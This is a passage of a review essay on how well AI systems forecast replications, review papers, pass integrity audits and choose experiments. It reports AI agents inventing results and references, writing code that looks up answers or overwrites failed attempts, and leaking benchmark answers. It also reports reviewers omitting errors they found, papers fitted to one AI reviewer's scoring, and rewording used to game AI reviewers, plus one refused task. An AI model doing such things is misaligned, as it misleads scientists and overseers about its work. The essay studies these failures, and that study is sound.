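To calculate them, we group the claims by forecast. Let r be the overall replication rate, r_k the rate in group k, and p_k the forecast for that group.

- Uncertainty is r(1 − r). It depends only on the claims and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them replicate.
- Resolution is the average of (r_k − r)² over all claims. It is high when the forecasts sort the claims into groups with very different replication rates.
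- Calibration error is the average of (p_k − r_k)² over all claims. It is zero when every forecast matches the rate in its group.

Suppose there are ten claims. Four of the first five replicate, and one of the last five does. The table shows three ways of forecasting whether each one replicates.

| Forecast for first five | Forecast for last five | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
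|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two forecasters separate the claims equally well, but the second is far too optimistic and scores worse than the third, who knows nothing about the claims. The first could do better only by distinguishing between claims within each group.

### Three rounds of forecasts

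In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams forecast whether research claims would replicate. They received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim, with a p-value of 0.006, was that people who saw more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. Teams could train their systems on hundreds of earlier replication outcomes and submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, of which the Center counted the best.

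| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | 4 points below the top fifth | 33% | 29% |

In round 1, every team's forecasts scored better than random numbers but worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The forecasts carried almost no information, since about half the claims replicated regardless of the confidence level assigned to them.

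The Center then released the outcomes for training, and predictions improved in round 2. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models matched or beat earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. Calibration also improved, but the teams were still overconfident at both extremes. According to the Center for Open Science, claims with the lowest scores replicated more often than forecast, and claims with the highest scores less often. Seven of the 15 teams were new, so the gain may reflect new entrants as well as the extra training data.

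A ranking can remain useful even when calibration worsens, as happened in Round 3. The top-rated claims still replicated about twice as often as the bottom-rated ones, but seven teams scored worse than if they had given every claim a 50% chance. The Center for Open Science attributes part of the decline to a modest loss of resolution and thinks weaker calibration may have mattered more. Uncertainty was about 0.25 in all three rounds, so the claims were not inherently harder to forecast.

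One possible cause is that the teams had learned from rounds in which slightly more than half the claims replicated, and expected the same again. This can't be the whole explanation, because forecasting ten percentage points too high throughout adds only 0.01 (0.1²) to the Brier score of an otherwise perfectly calibrated forecaster. Overconfidence about the highest-rated claims probably added more, since those claims replicated much less often than forecast. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. There were only 41, so the replication rates for the top and bottom fifths rest on about eight claims each and are rough.

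It is still unclear how much language models contributed. The Center for Open Science let teams in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* use language models, agents or any other automated method, and its reports on the three rounds don't identify the winning methods. The rules require every team to publish a description of its method at the end, and the Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026. Its target for practical use is for models to score consistently below 0.20.

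### Recall and simple cues

The improvement in round 2 is unlikely to be due to language models having memorized the replication results. The outcomes of the first round were not public when teams made their forecasts, and SCORE published its main results in April 2026, three months after the deadline for the second round. A model could still have had access to criticism of a famous study, or to the results of another attempt to repeat it.

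Simple cues are a more serious worry. Vu and Faridani forecast replications with a formula that uses no information about what a study was about or the quality of its design. They estimated how large true effects tend to be in each field from the original studies' test statistics, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. They then calculated each finding's chance of replicating from this estimate, the finding's p-value, and the rule the replicators used to set their sample size.

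On 70 findings for which researchers had also run prediction markets, the formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The formula did better in economics, the markets in social science, and the two tied in psychology. The overall difference is too small to show that the formula is better, but the formula did about as well as a crowd of academics who could have read the papers. A machine with a similar score may have learned little more than that small p-values are a good sign. The Center's reports compare the teams with a constant and with random numbers, both much easier to beat than a good formula.

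Some evidence suggests that papers contain more information than these cues capture. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* found that using a paper's text improved predictions on held-out studies, even after accounting for subfield, general topic and statistical power. It is less clear whether the text reveals weak science or only how people write about weak results.

Using cues is reasonable for deciding which of a thousand old papers to check first. It is riskier for AI-generated papers, because an agent can run many analyses and report the one with the smallest p-value, and a predictor trained on human papers would not adjust for that selection. Round 3 suggests that even switching from one project to another within human research can worsen a predictor's calibration.

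### Predicting experiments before seeing their results

A model that forecasts whether a finding will replicate starts from the reported result. A harder test is to predict the result from a description of the experiment. This measures understanding of the subject more directly, but it is a weaker test of robustness. Predictions are usually scored against the original paper's result, so a model can get full credit for predicting a spurious finding.

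*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test with 200 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair is real, and the other is a version with a substantially different result. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. The models were right more often when they were more confident.

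The abstract whose wording was more predictable to a model counted as its choice, so a model could have chosen correctly because it had memorised the original text or because the editing was clumsy. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues found no sign of memorisation, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were given only the altered sentences, so they had also been using the background and methods. These results are good evidence that the simplest cues don't explain the models' accuracy. But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from the set-up alone.

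*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, which postdate the models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, some asked for a number within an acceptable range, and the rest asked for a written prediction. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%, so neither group did well.

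The experts' ratings were a much better guide than the models' to which predictions to trust. On a scale of 1 to 5, both experts and models rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to about 80% on those they considered very feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every rating they gave. A researcher could therefore skip the experiments that experts are sure about and run the others, but the models' ratings offer no such guide. The models' accuracy did rise with the experts' ratings, so some questions were easier for the models, but their own ratings didn't identify which.

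Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked background knowledge. Giving the models facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points, even when the models already knew some of those facts. Most models did worse when they first wrote their own background notes.

SciPredict switched off web search, and *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) suggests that search can inflate forecasting scores. It split 500 forecasting questions by whether the source paper came out before or after each model's training data ended. Without web search, three models scored 0.85, 0.67 and 0.77 on multiple-choice questions about the older papers, and 0.82, 0.57 and 0.72 on the newer ones. On yes-or-no questions they did slightly better on the newer papers, so recall seems to have helped only a little. Web search raised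 the multiple-choice scores on newer papers to 0.92, 0.76 and 0.81, but most of that gain disappeared when the search had a date limit, so the models had probably been finding the published answers.

The newest models in SciPredict were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and forecasting has improved since. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which reports that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. It also cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test.

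*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models predict the results of laboratory experiments. The models had up to eight hours per task to search, calculate and run simulations. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, which differed only in one additive, by how much product they gave. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking and the measured one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best of 13 set-ups averaged 0.478 and the worst 0.227. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were all in the stronger group. Tu and colleagues chose many of these tasks partly for their difficulty, so the averages would probably differ on a random sample of experiments.

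They also wrote 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results no model could have seen in training or found online. Twelve of the 13 set-ups did significantly better than chance on these tasks, which is strong evidence that the models can forecast results without relying on recall. But the agents submitted only rankings, so the test can't show whether their confidence has become a better guide to whether they are right.

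Astra took almost five times as long at its highest reasoning setting as at medium, with no detectable gain. Longer reasoning did help several models considerably in the Livermore tests, but those agents had measurements to reason about. In the runs that Tu and colleagues read closely, agents often calculated a quantity that was easy to simulate but didn't determine the outcome. Some replaced an accurate early ranking with a worse one because of an assumption they hadn't checked.

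The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two agents' rankings was 0.52, compared with 0.33 between an agent's ranking and the measurements. In BrainBench, too, models found the same items difficult, and these overlapped little with the items human experts found difficult. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and adding a human forecaster may help more than adding another model.

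## Can AI reviewers tell sound papers from convincing ones?

Few AI-generated papers will be replicated, so readers rely on reviewers to decide which to trust. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can check whether the abstract agrees with the tables, whether the design could answer the question and whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers. But the manuscript is the authors' own account, so a reviewer also needs the code, data and logs (called artifacts) to check whether the code implements the method described and how many runs the authors left out.

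Reviewers find many more problems when they can check a paper's claims against its code, logs and raw outputs. FARS, an automated research system built by the company Analemma, has written more than 100 papers. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 reviews in which reviewers made this comparison, and in 44.0% of them the reviewers described at least one integrity problem. The most common kind was a fault in the experimental design, which appeared in 22.7% of reviews. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the manuscript alone, so the 44.0% overstates what access to the files added.

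### Acceptance as a yardstick

Developers of research agents often cite acceptance at a conference as evidence of quality, but one acceptance is weak evidence about a paper because human peer review is so noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each rejects about half of the papers that the other accepts. Two committees choosing at random at the same rate would disagree on about 38, so the reviewers do detect some real differences between papers.

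Selective reporting further weakens acceptance as evidence that a paper is sound. If a developer submits 20 poor papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets in. Hearing only about that one is like seeing only the one significant result out of 20 tests. Sakana AI chose which three of the AI Scientist's papers to submit, but it reported all three outcomes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) avoids the choice by reporting every run of an agent that picked its own questions.

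People may also have done some of the work on an accepted AI paper. In 2025, the language-research conference ACL accepted a paper by an AI agent called Zochi, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) notes that humans helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

### Agreement with human experts

The same noise affects any test that scores an AI reviewer by its agreement with human reviewers. To account for it, *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) also measured how well the human reviewers agreed with one another. Their reviews came from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and social science. GPT-5 Pro received each paper once, with the experts' rating form and no tools, and gave percentile scores for overall quality and six narrower criteria.

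On overall quality, the rank correlation between two experts was 0.43. Across 45 papers, the correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average was 0.52, but averaging removes some of the experts' noise, which raises the correlation. After Klotzbücher and colleagues corrected for this, it was 0.44. So the model ranked papers about as well as one more expert would, though with so few papers the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.70.

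GPT-5 Pro was less good at judging how far apart papers were in quality. It scored them about 6 points higher than the experts did and gave very strong and very weak papers scores closer to the middle. Its scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.34 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. This measure depends on the size of differences as well as their order. The model raised nearly all of the experts' main criticisms of some papers but missed important ones on others.

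In some other comparisons, AI reviews scored higher than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat a set of unusually good human reviews on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that ChatGPT judged some of the comparisons, and that the editors who judged others had not read the papers as closely as a referee would. King and Worthington also cite two recent studies with opposite results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

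A review can be thorough, polite and useful to the authors and still misjudge the paper's central finding. In a survey at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, authors preferred AI reviews in more categories than they preferred human ones. But Li points out that they also named weak big-picture judgement as one of the AI reviews' main faults.

### Planted errors

Ebadian and colleagues planted flaws in research designs to test models' judgement, and the same method works for reviewers of finished papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors affected the mathematics, the numbers, the citations or the paper's general consistency. They ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the results. A panel of models decided whether each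 review had mentioned the error. The researchers compared the panel's decisions with a person's on only one paper.

The table shows the share of errors that some of the 12 systems found. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt has hundreds of lines of instructions on what to check. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and Skepthical is the researchers' own system.

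| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
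| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |

The ability to run code helped only when the agent used it. With the short prompt, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and found more errors than Opus 4.7 did with the same prompt and no tools. The gains were in errors that a script can check, with detection rising from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical ones. Tools made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check.

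Similarly, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical has to retrieve the cited papers, whereas Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models' training had already covered the literature.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly wrong. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

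Reviewers can find an error more easily when it contradicts something else in the paper than when it consists of missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system's review raised the possibility of unreported measures or exclusions. A reviewer who doesn't consider that possibility has little chance of catching selective reporting.

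Pooling reviewers finds more errors, but it also produces more comments to read. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were right. Detection rates mean little without knowing how many comments are right, as a larger test shows. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading medical and general-science journals had just published. Three-quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the rate varied from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. When the articles contained a planted flaw, the models detected it 17.0% to 60.5% of the time.

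A harsh review of a published article may be correct, since leading journals do publish flawed work. But a model that recommends major revision for every article doesn't help an editor choose between them. Ho and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards leniency, when models judged research plans.

Smaller models do worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion, and the best system found 27% of the errors. It had identified some of the others in its working notes but left them out of the review.

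### Good writing and good science

Treating clear writing as a sign of careful work is risky with AI output, because models are better at presentation than at accuracy. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 178 real requests, which users had sent to a commercial scientific agent. Three AI judges, who could open the files each run produced, scored the work out of 10 on eight qualities. Communication averaged 7.33 and scientific accuracy 6.22, and every model scored higher on communication. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges noted in 31.4% of assessments.

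No human experts scored the same work, so the gap may be partly due to the judges marking writing more generously. The judges also disagreed about which model was best. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 5.

Authors can exploit a reviewer's preference for good writing. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording only the abstract, with the science unchanged, could substantially raise AI reviewers' scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler method, which it calls paper laundering, in which asking a model once to rewrite the paper raises its scores. This needs no hidden instructions to the reviewer and breaks no current conference rule, since authors may openly use AI to improve their prose. An agent trained or selected for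 high review scores could learn to do the same without anyone intending to deceive.

### Reviewing the files as well as the paper

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that agents introduced into their own papers, whereas in the planted-error tests evaluators added errors to papers written by others. Its test, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents 13 topics in computer science, and each agent wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 117. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Kimi K2.5.

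The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and outputs. Finally, pairs of researchers compared each paper with its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
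| Results or settings don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan or paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged by manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers did about as well as people's. The Stanford reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to a sample it had rejected, and Claude Code's average fell between the two. Claude Code also scored half a point higher than Codex, but that lead shrank to a tenth of a point when the files were available. Codex tended to run small studies and report them accurately, often calling them pilots, while Claude Code wrote fuller papers that more often didn't match their own data.

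The mismatches range in seriousness from invented results or comparisons that the agent never ran to settings in the text that differ from those in the code. References count as false if they don't exist or if they have the wrong authors or publication details. Reviewers can find some faults without the files. They can look up references, and they can tell that an experiment is limited if the paper states that it used one small dataset.

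Zhang and colleagues advise against using the Stanford reviewer alone, mainly because it barely separates good papers from bad ones. The average scores of the accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 1.52 points with human reviewers and by 0.25 with the Stanford reviewer. The researchers read the Stanford reviewer's reviews and judged them favourable for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. That gives a d' of about 0.7, where 0 means no ability to tell the two groups apart.

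The human figure exaggerates the contrast because ICLR based its decisions partly on those same scores. Accepted papers were therefore bound to have high scores, and a second human committee would have shown a smaller gap. But a gap of 0.25 points is still very small, and the same reviewer missed well over half of the planted errors in the astrophysics test.

The fall in scores once reviewers could see the files is weaker evidence. The reviewers changed at the same time, so stricter judging may explain some of the fall. Human papers might also have lost points, but nobody reviewed them in the same way. Comparing the papers with their files is more convincing, because whether a reported number matches the output doesn't depend on how strict the reviewer is. From this inspection, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference. Newer models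 may well do better, but Codex's work did not improve when Zhang and colleagues gave it much more powerful hardware.

### A society of 936 agents

The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a larger experiment in which agents reviewed one another's work and could run one another's code. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies. The agents belonged to 35 human laboratories and shared a preprint server and chat rooms. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account of the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

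Agents often caught their own mistakes. In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected one of their own claims before publication, some within hours of announcing it. Nobody knows how many errors they failed to correct. The community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This shows that agents don't always declare success, at least where positive results earn no extra credit.

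In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees, which produced 1,408 reviews for less than $53. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so they would object to a paper that admits a limitation almost as often as to one that hides it.

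A guest editor separated good objections from bad ones by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees were therefore useful for suggesting what to check, but their major and minor labels were a rough guide to which criticisms mattered.

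Reading the code was also fast. When the referees were unavailable, the editor examined the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

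The agents were much better at producing correct numbers than at interpreting them. Audits recomputed headline findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that there was no effect, a mistake that is very easy to make when an experiment is underpowered. The journal found overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Once, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

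The study also had two Gemini models rate 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher out of 10 for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, and 0.39 points lower for novelty. These ratings deserve little weight because the judges were given only the text, and elsewhere in the study all 21 set-ups of text-only judges failed a basic test that used papers with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured replication process.

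Counting the papers' contributions gives clearer evidence on novelty. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. About 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The comparison favours the human papers, because they had been through a selection process that rewards novelty and the agent studies had not. Even so, Maier notes that when people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

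### What an integrity audit can establish

ScientistTwo, a system from Google, aims to develop new methods that beat existing ones. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it 107 problems from papers at leading machine-learning conferences, along with the papers' code. It improved on the published method in 86 cases, by a median of 7.7%, and wrote a paper on each. Two AI reviewers scored these papers and the human-written papers they started from.

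| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, accepted | 5 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | 38 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| ICML 2026, spotlights | 64 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| ScientistTwo | 86 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

ScientistTwo revises its drafts in response to ScholarPeer, so its high score from ScholarPeer is unsurprising. The Stanford reviewer is a fairer test because it wasn't used to develop the system. It scored ScientistTwo's papers above the ordinary accepted papers but below the spotlights, which are papers a conference singles out. ScientistTwo's papers scored only 0.2 points higher than the NeurIPS papers, and in ResearchArena the same reviewer scored accepted papers just 0.25 points higher than rejected ones. ScientistTwo produced no papers for the 21 problems on which it failed, so those failures don't lower its average.

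Optimising a paper for one AI reviewer can eventually stop improving it. On the 49 ICML problems that produced a paper, the first round of review and new experiments raised the average ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 6.9 and the Stanford score from 5.6 to 5.8. The second round raised the ScholarPeer score to 7.6, while the Stanford score fell to 5.7. The first round may have fixed real weaknesses, but the second seems mostly to have fitted the papers to ScholarPeer's scoring.

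Nam and colleagues also ran an integrity audit on those 49 papers, which checks four things:

- running the code again gives the reported scores;
- the code follows the rules of the task;
- the references exist;
- the code implements the method that the paper describes.

The final papers passed every check, and none of their 1,814 references was invented. Without the agents that find and correct such faults, the code matched the described method in only 39 of 50 papers, and 19 of 1,840 references were false. This is an improvement on the agents in ResearchArena, and shows that a system can remove these faults when its designers specify what to look for. But because the correcting agents worked towards the same criteria as the audit, a perfect score is weaker evidence that the papers are free of faults nobody specified.

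In the Center for Open Science's terms, running the code again is a reproduction, not a robustness check or a replication. Selection is a particular worry with ScientistTwo, which tries many ideas on the full benchmark, keeps those that beat the published method, chooses the best and reports its results from that same benchmark. Some of the chosen idea's lead may be luck, and rerunning its code would produce the same score without showing how much of the lead was luck.

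Auditors can make mistakes as well. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an AI auditor on planted faults. The auditor found all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 22% of orphan experiments, which are recorded but not linked to any claim. An orphan experiment could be an unfavourable result that researchers chose to ignore. Auditors can also raise false alarms. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by Claude Code, cast doubt on a submission partly because it used "gpt-5" and "o3", which the report wrongly listed as non-existent models.

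An audit also depends on choosing the right thing to test. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATest, a tool that turns research claims into checks a computer can run. Its developers warn that passing a check does not certify the claim, because the check may leave out something important and reviewers may not notice. For ScientistTwo, the missing check is a test of each winning method on data not used to choose it.

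## Do agents choose the right experiments to run?

Reviews and audits happen after the experiments have been run. An agent that needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result has done worse than one that needs 20, even if both results are sound. The difference comes from which experiments each agent ran and what it learned from them. TasteVal, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how well agents choose and learn from experiments, and it provides the strongest evidence so far that models have taste in experiments.

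### Separating choices from coding

Most tests of research agents measure the choice of experiments and the ability to write working code together. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, reads the report that comes back and decides what to try next. It can't write or run experimental code. The second agent, the Coder, implements each experiment as described and may not suggest ideas or interpret the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the human experts in the comparison also use it to implement their experiments.

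TasteVal has eight machine-learning tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The topics include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. A separate published example shows the format. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Chinese to 12 million in Zulu, and must choose 500 million to train a small language model on. The score is the trained model's prediction error on clean text, averaged over the nine languages, so Zulu counts as much as Chinese. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later ideas.

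Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU), within an overall limit of 120 hours. The 40 hours include only time when the GPU is busy, not time spent thinking between experiments. After each experiment that produces a model to score, the Researcher sees the result on validation data. Its final result is the score on a test set it never sees.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature before starting, and none were allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models' results are averages over six attempts per task, so the comparison favours the experts.

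### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the number of GPU hours the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needed. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passes after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours at a score the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

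A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half the hardware would be enough, because the Researcher runs one experiment at a time and learns from each before designing the next.

This comparison works badly for models far from the expert's level. A very weak model may never reach the expert's first score, and a very strong one gets no credit for anything it does after passing the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points: GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5. They compare each model with the reference closest in release date and convert the result into expert units. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, comes from a comparison with Opus 5.

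The table gives the results for some of the 20 models. The last column compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
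| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

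More thinking between experiments helped. Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at maximum. It reached 2.11 when Jaffe and Sherburn required the model to write 200,000 tokens before it could idle during an experiment, though the gain over ordinary maximum effort could be due to chance. Under this requirement, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop early.

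### Why speed accelerated and final scores did not

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). The final scores have not sped up in the same way and have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

Both trends can hold because progress on a fixed problem slows down as a run goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 50% of their final score after 4 hours, 90% after 20 hours and 100% after 40. A model that finishes at the 50% level has a multiplier of 4/40, or 0.1. Finishing at 90% gives a multiplier of 0.5, and finishing at 100% gives 1. Moving from 90% to 100% improves the final score by only a ninth but doubles the multiplier, because the expert needed half the budget for the last 10%. As the expert's curve flattens, each small improvement in a model's score corresponds to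 more computing time.

The table shows the same pattern. From o1 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold, while the multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose 1.6-fold and the multiplier more than eightfold. Once a model overtakes the expert, its multiplier depends on how early it did so. The model's own progress also slows after that point, so Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead.

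Some of the acceleration may thus come from the shape of these curves and not from a sudden change in the models. The acceleration still matters to laboratories short of computing time, and forecasters of AI progress have begun to use it, but it doesn't mean that the models' best solutions are improving faster than before. However, the evidence doesn't rule out an acceleration in final scores. The largest change in their trend also came in December 2025, though it was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12).

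### Winning without checking for luck

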